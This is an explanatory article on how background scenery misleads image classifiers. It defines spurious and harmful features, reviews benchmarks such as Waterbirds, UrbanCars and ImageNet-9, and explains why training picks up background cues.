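# How background scenery misleads image classifiers

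## What is a background cue, and when does it cause an error?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "deer", "horse" or "sheep". It learns from photographs that people have labelled. Most photographs of deer also show a forest, because that is where people tend to meet deer. A classifier trained on them can learn the trunks, foliage and dappled light along with the animal. It may then report a deer in an empty forest, label a horse among trees as a deer, or miss a deer standing on a beach.

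Developers build such a program by gathering a large set of labelled photographs and running a training procedure, which adjusts millions of numbers inside the program until its answers match the labels as often as possible. They don't write a rule for "deer". The best-known set is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training photographs in each. Each label applies to the whole photograph, and the program usually gets no information about which pixels are deer and which are forest.

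A feature is a pattern in the image that can count towards an answer: an antler, a patch of brown fur, a vertical trunk. Just before it answers, a typical classifier has reduced the photograph to a list of numbers, its embedding, and each number measures roughly how strongly some pattern is present. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call this list the "neural feature vector"; in ResNet-50, a widely used network, it has 2,048 entries. For every class the program also stores a list of weights of the same length, which Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, treat as a kind of prototype of the class. The score of class k is then a plain sum:

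score(k) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Dφ_D + b

Here φ₁ to φ_D are the numbers in the embedding, w₁ to w_D are the weights for class k, and b is a constant for that class. The classifier picks the class with the highest score. If one number in the embedding responds to antlers and another to tree trunks, both can have a positive weight for "deer", and both then add to the deer score in the same way.

An object cue (many papers say "core feature") is a feature of the thing that the label names, such as a deer's antlers. A background cue is a feature of the surroundings that tends to accompany a class without being part of it, such as the forest. Singla and Feizi draw the line in nearly the same place: their core features are always part of the definition of the object, while the others merely tend to occur with it. (The "always" needs a little slack. Most female deer have no antlers, but antlers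 are still part of a deer when they are there.)

Background cues usually appear together. Trunks, leaves and green light, for example, usually occur in the same photograph and form a feature cluster, which is a group of features that act as one body of evidence. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026), which reads off a classifier's answer for each part of an image separately, gives two examples. Parts of the image away from the ball still produced the answer "basketball", often where there were players and a court. Military uniforms seemed to trigger "bearskin", the tall fur cap that some guards wear. Both examples come from looking through the images, not from measurement. They also show that people use the word "background" loosely, to cover things like basketball players as well as scenery.

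### Correlated, spurious, harmful

Even if most deer photographs show forests, a classifier does not necessarily mistake forests for deer. It could also make that mistake when most deer photographs show other backgrounds.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched all the classes of ImageNet for misleading features. Their paper, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), distinguishes correlated, spurious and harmful spurious features. Its clearest example is the bird feeder in hummingbird images. The feeder is a correlated feature if it frequently appears with hummingbirds but also appears without them. It becomes a spurious feature when a classifier learns to treat it as a feature of the class "hummingbird". It becomes a harmful spurious feature when the feeder alone is enough to make the classifier predict "hummingbird", even with no hummingbird in the picture.

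Taken literally, the set conditions are very weak. One photograph of a hummingbird next to a garden hose, plus one of a hose by itself, would satisfy them. The definition relies mainly on the word "frequently" to exclude such cases, and Neuhaus and colleagues set no threshold for it. A feeder is visible in only 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of one in another 15%, but that was enough to cause errors. They collected real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds that four different classifiers all labeled "hummingbird". They chose the photographs for this agreement, so the collection proves that the error exists but doesn't show how common it is. Some of the photographs show bees on the feeder, and the feeder still led the classifiers to answer "hummingbird", even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class and would have been correct.

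A feature that correlates with a class does not always become a spurious cue. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) describes BagNets, networks that score small square patches of an image one by one, so one can see exactly which parts of the image provide the evidence for a class. In the paper's example photograph of a deer, the BagNets made almost no use of the forest. Yet they often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background. One therefore has to test a classifier, not just inspect the photographs, to learn which of the available cues it uses.

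Not every spurious feature is harmful. A forest background, for example, helps if it makes a classifier slightly more confident that a half-hidden animal is a deer. Neuhaus and colleagues note that people also use context to become more confident in a judgment. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023), a test set of dog breeds on misleading backgrounds, adopts both the three-step definition and this caveat.

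Background cues can also cause errors that a test set does not reveal. If feeders appear in the test set only with hummingbirds, a classifier that labels an empty feeder "hummingbird" loses no accuracy, and Neuhaus and colleagues expect people to notice such errors only once the classifier is in use. Ordinary test photographs do reveal errors when two classes share the cue. For example, jets of water appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so classifiers label many fountains "fireboat".

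Researchers use the word "spurious" in several senses. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link, arising by chance or through some third factor. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examined 65 papers in the field and found that very few rely on a causal definition. Researchers instead object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalise to new data, a person would not use it, or it does social or ethical damage. The link between deer and forests is no coincidence, since deer live there for good reasons, and people expect to see them there too. The forest is still a bad cue because it fails when the deer is on a beach. For backgrounds, the most useful definition of a spurious correlation is therefore a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but fails in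 other conditions where the classifier is used.

### Three kinds of error

The most obvious error is when a classifier reports an object that isn't in the image, such as "deer" for an empty forest. The researcher Janelle Shane described a real case in Nautilus' *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018). Microsoft's image-labelling service tagged sheep in every photograph of green, treeless hills she tried, though none contained any sheep.

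A classifier can also mistake a visible object for one that the scenery suggests, such as a horse among trees for a deer. Shane found that sheep indoors were labeled as cats, and goats in trees were labeled as birds or occasionally giraffes.

A classifier can also miss an object because its scenery is unfamiliar, such as a deer on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) show this in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* with three photographs of cows and a commercial labelling service, Clarifai. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another seaside picture, its closest label was "mammal".

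These are all anecdotes from 2018, picked because they are striking. They show that such errors have occurred, but they don't show how often, or whether current systems still make them.

A classifier can make more than one kind of error on the same picture. If it must choose exactly one label and it labels the deer on the beach "seal", it has both missed the deer and based its label on the scenery. A service like Clarifai, which returns several labels, can instead leave the cow out. Neuhaus and colleagues' definition of a harmful feature covers only the empty forest, where the background alone triggers the label. If a classifier requires both antlers and trees to output "deer", the forest is not harmful in this sense, but the classifier will still miss every deer on the beach.

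### Errors with other causes

Many classification errors have nothing to do with the background. Changing the surroundings while leaving the animal as it is tests whether the background contributed to an error. If the answer changes, the background contributed. If the classifier calls a horse a deer in front of a forest, a stable and a blank wall, something else caused the error.

One such cause is texture bias, a tendency to rely on surface pattern and neglect shape. A classifier that labels a deerskin rug "deer" has this bias, but fur is part of the deer, so it is an object cue with too much influence. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) makes a similar distinction. Food tends to appear on plates but does not make something a plate, so a classifier that fails on an empty plate has learned a spurious correlation. The paper treats "overemphasized"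 features, which do have a causal tie to the class, as a separate type of failure. Texture and background cues can overlap, since grass and foliage are also textures. Li, Evtimov and colleagues measure reliance on each with separate tests in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They also found that classifiers learned to use a cue that is neither texture nor background, a watermark in Chinese characters on many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons.

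Labels are another source of error. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "notebook" and "laptop", and a classifier that picks the wrong one of such a pair has hardly made a mistake. Neuhaus and colleagues exclude these cases from their search. Classifiers also confuse things that look alike, such as two species of deer with similar coats. The background may still affect the choice if one species lives in woodland and the other in scrub, but only changing the background will show whether it did.

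The tench is a harder case. Most ImageNet photographs with this label show an angler holding the fish, as Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) point out in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. This explains why the BagNets treated fingers as evidence for the class. The hand is in front of the fish, so it is not background in the everyday sense. Singla and Feizi's test avoids this problem. They showed five paid annotators the image regions to which a feature responds and asked whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object, or the background. If most chose either a separate object or the background, the feature counted as spurious. (One of their own examples is "fingers" for the class "band aid".) By that rule the angler's hand is a background cue wherever it appears in the scene, because it is not part of the fish. A hand is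 very good evidence for a tench within ImageNet, but it can cause an error when the tench is in a pond with no hand in view, or when the hand holds a trout.

### Groups, Waterbirds and UrbanCars

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and the images it is later used to classify. Beery and colleagues study a simple case by training a classifier on camera-trap photographs from some locations and testing it on photographs from others, with the same species but new backgrounds. Camera traps are automatic cameras that biologists fix in one place to photograph passing animals. Lighting and camera angle change along with the background in photographs like these, so researchers build artificial images to isolate the effect of the background.

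The most widely used dataset of this kind is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They took bird photographs and pixel-level outlines of the birds from one existing collection, cut out each bird, and pasted it onto a scene from another, either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest). They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and mallards, as "waterbirds" and every other species as "landbirds". In the training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land.

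This gives four groups, where a group is all the images that share a class and a background type. *ExMap* (2024) lists their sizes in the training set of 4,795 images:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test images, Sagawa and colleagues instead spread each class evenly over land and water, partly because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure reliably. Their main measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst. A program that ignored the bird and answered "waterbird" whenever there was water and "landbird" whenever there was land would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. Its average on the balanced test images would also be about 95%, because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set. The program's failure would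 show only in its worst-group accuracy, which would be 0% because it would get every waterbird on land wrong.

Waterbirds has two classes and one misleading cue, and some of its images would be unlikely as real photographs, such as an albatross in a bamboo forest. Li and colleagues object mainly to the single cue, since real photographs contain several at once. Their dataset, UrbanCars, has two misleading cues, the background and an extra object. Each image shows a car in the centre, a scene behind it and another object to its right, all pasted together from separate collections. The classifier has to tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The scene may be urban, such as an alley or a crosswalk, or rural, such as a forest road. The extra object may also be urban, such as a fire hydrant or a stop sign, or rural, such as a cow or a horse.

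In training, the scene matches the car 95% of the time, and so does the extra object, independently of the scene. Both therefore match in 90.25% of the images, only the scene is unusual in 4.75%, only the object is unusual in another 4.75%, and both are unusual in 0.25%. These four combinations make eight groups because there are two kinds of car. The validation and test images are balanced. Li and colleagues do not think worst-group accuracy is enough, because it mostly reflects the images in which both cues mislead. So they report how far accuracy falls when only the scene is unusual, when only the object is, and when both are. These measurements show whether a classifier that has stopped relying on the alley has started to rely on the fire hydrant.

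CLIP is a family of models that learn to match images with their captions, using very large numbers of pairs collected from the web. A CLIP model turns each image and each piece of text into an embedding, and training brings the embeddings of matching pairs close together. To classify a photograph, one writes out the class names ("a photo of a deer", "a photo of a horse") and picks the name whose embedding is closest to that of the photograph. This is called zero-shot classification because the model uses written class names without training on labelled examples of the task. A CLIP model used in this way has not been trained on images that follow the 95% rule of Waterbirds or UrbanCars, so if the scenery misleads it, the link must come from its original training. Web images contain such links too. Li and colleagues found watermarks on many of the carton photographs in LAION, a web collection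 used to train some CLIP models.

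## How much can a classifier tell from the background alone?

One direct test is to remove the object from a photograph and see whether the classifier still gives the right label. Researchers did most of this work between 2016 and 2021, so the figures describe networks that are now old.

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, tested how well AlexNet, a network from 2012, could classify photographs from the background alone. Many ImageNet photographs come with a bounding box, a rectangle that marks where the object is. Zhu and colleagues blacked out everything inside the boxes and trained AlexNet from scratch on 289,031 of these photographs, excluding any in which the object took up more than half of the image. They then tested it on 50,000 other photographs with the objects blacked out. Its first guess was right 14.41% of the time, and the right answer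 was among its first five guesses 29.62% of the time. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1% and 0.5%.

An ordinary AlexNet, trained on whole photographs, scored 58.19% on whole photographs but only 3.83% on the blacked-out ones. It may have learned little about scenery, or the large black rectangles may have lowered its score because nothing in its training looked like them. The reverse test suggests that the rectangles are at least part of the explanation, because the network trained on backgrounds scored only 4.26% on whole photographs, which contain the same kind of scenery it had learned from. So 3.83% probably understates what an ordinary AlexNet gets from the background, while 14.41% is what a network can get when it has only backgrounds to learn from.

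People are much worse than networks at classifying a photograph from its background alone. Zhu and colleagues merged ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 127 to make the task manageable, and gave volunteers 256 photographs, which took them about two minutes each. With the object blacked out, the volunteers' first answer was right 18.36% of the time and the network's 41.65%. With only the object visible, the volunteers were right 81.25% of the time and a network trained on objects 75.32%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the background network was trained on hundreds of thousands of blacked-out photographs and Zhu and colleagues mention no such practice for the volunteers. Still, ImageNet's backgrounds clearly contain more information about the class than people normally use.

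Background information adds little once a network has a clear view of the object. A network trained on cropped images of objects got 60.82%. When Zhu and colleagues added the background network's scores, the result rose only to 61.75%.

### ImageNet-9

A black rectangle also reveals the object's size and proportions. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) criticised the earlier test for the bias that such patches introduce, and built a set of images that separates object and scenery in several ways. The set, ImageNet-9, sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. "Dog" covers 116 of ImageNet's original classes, and "fish" covers 16. They used broad classes because too few photographs have bounding boxes to fill the original ones. Each broad class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images.

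Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of photographs with an algorithm called GrabCut. To make a background without an object, they filled the hole with tiled copies of the largest strip of the photograph outside the object's bounding box. They avoided software that invents a plausible filling because it may have learned the associations they wanted to measure. It might, for example, fill a hole in a flower with an insect. They also checked the test images by hand and removed bad cut-outs and backgrounds that still contained the object's class, such as a second dog without a bounding box.

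This gave them the original images and seven altered versions:

| Version | Object | Background | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | Ordinary accuracy |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged | Scenery, plus the size of the box |
| Only-BG-T | Rectangle filled with tiled scenery | Unchanged | Scenery, with less trace of the box |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | Scenery, plus the object's outline |
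| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | The object by itself |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From the same class | The effect of cutting and pasting |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random class | The object with uninformative scenery |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From the next class in a fixed order | The object with scenery that always suggests another class |

Xiao and colleagues trained networks on the three versions without objects. On the original photographs, these networks were right 42% to 49% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing among nine classes. They did better on test images altered in the same way as their training images: 50% for the tiled version, 54% for black rectangles and 71% for black silhouettes. A silhouette keeps the outline of the bird or fish, which reveals a lot about the class, so the 71% doesn't measure the background alone.

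Even in the tiled version, the edges of the filled rectangle can still show how big the object was. To measure the effect of this clue, Xiao and colleagues took a network trained only on objects against black and tested it on images without objects. It classified about 23% of them correctly, twice the rate expected from guessing. Some of the other networks' accuracy on such images may therefore come from object size.

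### The background gap

These tests show what a network can learn from scenery. To measure how much scenery affects a network when the object is present, Xiao and colleagues calculated the background gap, which is accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class (Mixed-Same) minus accuracy on the same objects pasted onto random backgrounds (Mixed-Rand).

They measured it for ten networks. Five had trained on all of ImageNet and five only on ImageNet photographs of the nine classes, including those without bounding boxes. The figures are percentages, except for the gap, which is in percentage points:

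| Network | Training set | Original | Same-class background | Random background | Background gap | No object (tiled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | ImageNet | 91.0 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 | 15.7 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | ImageNet | 95.6 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 | 17.8 |
| Wide-ResNet-50x2 | ImageNet | 95.8 | 81.7 | 73.0 | 8.7 | 20.7 |
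| DPN-92 | ImageNet | 96.8 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 7.8 | 20.6 |
| AlexNet | Nine classes | 86.7 | 76.2 | 54.2 | 22.0 | 41.5 |
| ShuffleNet | Nine classes | 95.7 | 86.7 | 69.4 | 17.3 | 43.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Nine classes | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 | 43.6 |
| Wide-ResNet-50x2 | Nine classes | 97.2 | 90.6 | 78.0 | 12.6 | 45.1 |
| VGG16-BN | Nine classes | 97.6 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 13.0 | 45.7 |

The gap is 6 to 14 points for the networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes.

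The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classifies 96.2% of the original images, 82.3% of those with the object pasted onto a background from its own class, and 76.3% of those with a random background. The first drop, of 13.9 points, comes from cutting and pasting, which leaves rough edges and traces of the old background. The misleading scenery accounts for the other 6.0 points. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure the background's effect as the gap between the two sets of pasted images, rather than the full 19.9-point drop from the originals.

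All five networks trained on ImageNet lose more accuracy to pasting than to misleading scenery, while the five trained on the nine classes lose more to the scenery. The ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes loses 6.4 points to pasting and 14.3 to misleading scenery.

The gap probably understates the background's effect. "Bird" covers 52 ImageNet classes, so a duck pasted onto a background from an owl photograph counts as having a same-class background, and some of the accuracy lost from pasting may be due to unsuitable scenery. Random backgrounds can also suit the object by chance. Mixed-Next prevents most of these chance matches by always taking the background from another class, and the nine-class ResNet-50's accuracy falls further, from 75.6% to 71.2%.

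Xiao and colleagues could not explain why ResNet-50 has less than half the gap when it trains on all of ImageNet. One idea was that finer classes force a network to look at the object, since two breeds of dog may appear in the same kind of garden. They trained networks on the same photographs with either 144 fine classes or nine broad ones, and the fine classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. Another idea was that more data helps, but training on sixteen times as many photographs of these classes hardly changed the gap. Adding photographs of other classes might still reduce it.

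A later test also suggests that the training data matter. In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) pasted ImageNet objects onto new photographs of scenes and textures, and onto white, black and random-noise backgrounds. They report in the supplement that the difficulty of certain classes depends more on the training data than on the network's design.

### Images that need their background

Xiao and colleagues also tested a network on three versions of each image: the whole image, the object on a random background, and the background with the object removed. They counted an image as requiring its background if the network was right on the whole image but wrong on the object with a random background. About 35% of the images met this condition. The network classified some of these correctly from the background alone, and the rest only from the whole image.

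This figure is for networks trained on the smaller version of ImageNet-9, not for image classifiers in general. The ResNet-50 among them got 86.0% on the original images, well below most of the networks in the table. Cutting and pasting also inflates the figure, since an image that a network gets wrong only because of a ragged outline still counts as requiring its background. The same ResNet-50 fell to 73.8% even with backgrounds from the same class. The nine-class ResNet-50 in the table, trained on about four times as many photographs, misclassified only 24.4% of the objects on random backgrounds, so for that network no more than 24.4% of images can require their background.

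The background misled the network much less often than it helped. In about 3% of the images, the network recognised the object on a random background but gave the whole image the same wrong class that it gave the background alone.

All these figures come from the June 2020 preprint. The abstract of the 2021 conference version lists the same main findings, and Xiao and colleagues changed only one number in it, raising the rate at which a deliberately chosen background can mislead a network from 87.5% to 88%.

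### Accuracy and the use of backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues compared ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones got more information from backgrounds, yet made fewer mistakes when the background was misleading. The more accurate a network was on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the more accurate it tended to be on every altered version, including those without objects. But accuracy on pasted objects rose faster than accuracy on backgrounds alone, and the background gap tended to shrink.

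The five ImageNet networks in the table follow this trend only roughly. EfficientNet-b0 is more accurate than MobileNet-v3 but scores lower on the background alone. ResNet-50 has the smallest gap but is only third in ImageNet accuracy.

Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, found the same pattern in 32 networks, using 31,801 ImageNet photographs. They first covered the object with a white patch. ResNet-18, which was right on 74.3% of the unmodified photographs, still got 0.89% of the covered ones right. A much larger ResNeXt-101, trained on the order of a billion images, got 87.4% of the unmodified photographs and 5.88% of the covered ones right. They then kept the object and replaced the background with plain white or a texture. Accuracy dropped sharply, but less for the more accurate networks.

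The first half of this result is open to some doubt because, as Sehwag and colleagues point out, the boxes don't always cover every object. If a photograph shows several ants and only some have a box, the white patch leaves the others visible. Sehwag and colleagues assume this affects all networks alike, but a more accurate network is presumably better at recognising a leftover ant. Part of the rise from 0.89% to 5.88% may therefore not come from scenery. The ImageNet-9 result is less open to this objection because Xiao and colleagues removed such images from their test set by hand.

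The second half has a different weakness, which is that white and textured backgrounds don't suggest a wrong class the way a forest suggests "deer". The test therefore mostly shows what happens when the usual scenery is gone. The results also depend heavily on which replacement is used. On VOC12, another collection of photographs, accuracy fell from 95% to 75% with white backgrounds and to 46% with textures, although both remove all the original scenery.

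A better network can be both better at guessing a missing object from the background and less easily misled by the background when an object is present. When there is no object, the answer depends on the scenery alone. When there is an object in front of unsuitable scenery, the answer depends on whether the object or the scenery adds more to the score of its class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a weak network a forest adds 4 to the score for "deer" and a horse's features add 3 to the score for "horse". The network will call a horse in a forest a deer. In a better network, the forest might add 5 to "deer" and the horse 7 to "horse". This network will label the horse correctly, and it is also more likely to guess "deer" when a deer has been cut out of a forest picture.

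Xiao and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why better networks extract more information from the background. Networks may need the background to reach their reported accuracy, or their design or training may favour background features whether or not they are needed.

Most of these tests cut the image up in some way. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (2022) instead reports tests that covered either the object or the background with random noise. Noise on the object did more damage on average, but in some cases noise on the background hurt highly accurate models much more.

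### Pixels that mean nothing to people

People can see why a forest or a bird feeder might suggest a class, but some of the evidence that classifiers use is much harder to recognise. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (NeurIPS 2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues looked for small sets of pixels that are enough for a network to give its usual answer. They started with a whole image and kept removing the pixels whose loss would least reduce the network's confidence, until only a few remained.

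Carter and colleagues first kept only 5% of the pixels in each image from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes. A ResNet18 network trained on whole images correctly classified 95.2% of the whole test images and 94.8% of the reduced ones. Four people who looked at a sample of the reduced images were right only 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for people on whole images and 10% for guessing. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image where people see nothing meaningful.

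The selected pixels were also useful to other networks. New networks trained only on reduced images were about 95% accurate on reduced test images. On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues kept 10% of the pixels. A network called Inception v3 trained on these images was 71.4% accurate, compared with about 77% for the standard version on whole images.

The result depends on which 5% or 10% of the image is kept. The selection procedure starts from the whole image, object included, and keeps the pixels that best support the answer the network has already given. The choice of pixels may reveal that answer, and a new network could learn to use it. When Carter and colleagues picked 5% of the CIFAR-10 pixels at random, the ResNet18 trained on whole images did no better than chance. New ResNet18 networks trained on randomly reduced images reached 51% accuracy, still about five times chance. That is a cleaner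 measure of how much information a few scattered pixels contain.

Some of the selected pixels were clearly background. In one ImageNet photograph of a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. In a photograph of a giant panda, they included bamboo, and in one of a traffic light, they were in the sky. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they were concentrated near the borders, while the objects are often near the centre. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

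The positions are weaker evidence for this than they look. Carter and colleagues had to use a faster version of their procedure for the larger ImageNet photographs. On CIFAR-10, that version selected more pixels near the edges than the original did, so part of the pattern may come from the procedure. An image can also contain several sets of pixels that are each enough for the same answer. The bamboo is part of one such set, but the network might still have recognised the panda by its face.

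The experiment also shows that a person who looks through photographs for suspicious scenery will miss some of the evidence a network uses. People may not be able to see the pattern even when everything else is removed, and ordinary test accuracy can hide it, as it can with the hummingbird feeders. Such patterns may also be related to errors. On CIFAR-10, the sets of pixels behind wrong answers were consistently smaller than those behind right ones. One would expect the opposite, because the networks were less confident in their wrong answers and should have needed more pixels to reach the same confidence.

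## Why does training teach a classifier the scenery as well as the object?

Deer and forests often appear together in the photographs, so the link between them exists before training starts. Photographers strengthen such links because they go where an animal is easy to find and choose scenes that look good. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that most ImageNet photographs labelled "butterfly" also show flowers. Butterflies also land on walls and bare soil, but presumably fewer people photograph them there.

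The way people collect a dataset can add links that don't exist in nature. Kirichenko and colleagues mention networks that learned to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays partly from metal tokens specific to each hospital. Such a token predicts pneumonia if the disease is more common in one hospital's scans than in another's. Researchers call it dataset bias when a dataset differs systematically from the part of the world it is supposed to represent.

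The link between scenery and animal can also change with the season. Lynch and colleagues imagine someone who photographs two groups of animals in Russia during the summer. One group lives in a tundra and a forest in the east, the other by a lake and on a mountain in the west. In winter the groups swap places, so the scenery now points to the wrong group. More summer photographs would not have helped, because they would all contain the same link between scenery and group. A classifier can't use scenery to tell apart two species from the same group, so it also has to learn something about the animals.

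### Average error rewards any useful clue

Training uses a number called the loss, which is high for an image if the classifier gives the right answer a low probability. The training procedure, gradient descent, changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss over all the images, and repeats this step many thousands of times. The average loss does not depend on whether a pattern the classifier uses belongs to the animal or to the forest behind it.

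A rule that classifies Waterbirds images by background alone is right on 95% of the training images. The two groups it gets wrong contain only 240 of the 4,795 images, so they hardly affect the average.

Suppose that a network has also learned to recognise the birds, and is right 90% of the time in every group. Using the bird alone would then give a higher average error than using the background alone. If the bird looks like a waterbird but the background is land, the odds are 9 to 1 for "waterbird" from the bird and 19 to 1 for "landbird" from the background, so answering "landbird" gives the lower average error. This assumes that the two clues fail independently and ignores that landbirds are more common in the set. To minimise average error, the network should follow the bird over the background only once it recognises birds more than 95% of the time.

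*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), a theoretical paper, makes a similar point for regression, where a model outputs a number instead of choosing a class. It measures the model's reliance on the background by how closely the output still follows the label "boat" when the input has a boat's background but an unrelated object. It proves a trade-off between this reliance and the test loss, so relying on the background can improve performance as long as the new images come from the same source as the training images.

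This explains why a classifier uses scenery when it can't recognise the object reliably, but not why it would do so when the object alone is enough. A network that always recognised the bird would make no errors that the background could help correct. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, make this objection to much of the earlier theory and point out that classifiers rely on backgrounds even in tasks where the object's shape fully determines the label.

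### Why a cluster has an advantage

A small calculation illustrates one way this can happen, but it leaves out a lot of what real networks do.

Suppose a classifier separates deer from horses with a weighted sum of features, like the score in the first section, and answers "deer" if the sum is positive and "horse" if it is negative. It has one object feature, such as antlers, and k background features, such as trunks, leaves and green light. In the training photographs, every deer is in a forest and every horse is in a field. Each feature is +1 in every deer photograph and −1 in every horse photograph, so each one predicts the label perfectly.

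All the weights start at zero. Gradient descent changes a weight according to the values of its feature in the training images. Since all the features have the same values in every image, all the weights change by the same amount at every step. After training they all equal some number w, and the totals are:

- object: w
- background cluster: w + w + … + w = kw

With nine background features and a weight of w = 0.5 on each feature, a deer in a forest gets 4.5 points from the forest and 0.5 from its antlers. If the deer is in a field, the antlers still add 0.5 but the background subtracts 4.5, so the score is −4 and the classifier labels the deer a horse. With k background features, the score for a deer in a field is w − kw, which is negative whenever k is at least 2.

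Many training procedures also add a penalty for large weights, usually the sum of their squares. This doesn't correct the imbalance. A total weight W on a single feature costs W². If the same total is spread evenly over k features, each has a weight of W/k, and the cost is

k × (W/k)² = W²/k

The cluster's nine features can therefore produce the same score as the antlers with a ninth of the penalty. The penalty is smallest when the classifier uses all ten features equally, which is the same split that gradient descent reached without the penalty.

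Whether the classifier relies more on the forest or the deer depends on how many numbers in the embedding respond to each. A deer, like a forest, has many parts. If nine numbers responded to its antlers, ears, muzzle and legs and only one to the forest, the classifier would rely more on the deer.

The calculation also assumes that the training data has no exceptions, and even one changes the result completely. Suppose one training photograph shows a deer in a field. Let a be the weight on the object and B the total weight on the background. We want the smallest weights that give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The ordinary images give the condition a + B ≥ 1, and the exception gives a − B ≥ 1. If B is positive, a must be larger than 1, so the smallest weights are a = 1 and B = 0. The classifier therefore gives the background no weight, however many background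 features there are.

Nagarajan and colleagues start from the same case with a single background feature. Gradient descent approaches the solution with the smallest weights, called the max-margin classifier, if training goes on long enough and a weighted sum can separate the classes. Networks trained on Waterbirds still rely on the background, even though the dataset contains 240 exceptions. By the reasoning above, a single exception, such as one deer in a field, should be enough to prevent this.

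### Easy features come first

The calculation treated antlers and trunks as equally easy to detect. A real network has to learn its own features, and some are easier to learn than others. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how much this matters in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to produce simple solutions. The paper defines a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. If all deer are on one side of a line and all horses on the other, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four pieces.

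Shah and colleagues made artificial data with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which perfectly predicted the label. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples so that it no longer matched the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features at once didn't affect accuracy, even when there were 249 of them. Yet the networks were able to learn the complex features, and reached full accuracy when they were trained without the simple one.

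Shah and colleagues repeated the test with images. Each image had a handwritten digit above a small photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four common types of network learned only the digits. Replacing the photographs did not change their answers, although one of the networks could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

In these experiments a single simple feature beat 249 complex ones, the opposite of what the cluster calculation suggests. The number of features probably matters only when they are about equally easy to learn.

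Networks can rely on a simple feature even when it is less reliable than a complex one. Shah and colleagues made a version of the artificial data in which the simple feature gave the right answer at most 95% of the time and every complex feature was always right. The networks used only the simple feature and classified about 95% of new examples correctly, when they could have reached 100%. The experiment separates a feature's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Shah and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on availability by Hermann and Lampinen, which used colour, shape and texture. In those experiments, training increased the networks' reliance on useful features that could already be partly read out of an untrained network.

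This applies to photographs only if scenery is simpler than the object, which Shah and colleagues hypothesise but don't test. The hypothesis is plausible for a uniform stretch of grass or water, since a network can detect colour and fine texture in a small patch, but it is less obvious for a kitchen or a city street. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier work used partly artificial images because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They provide one and prove that the bias exists, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

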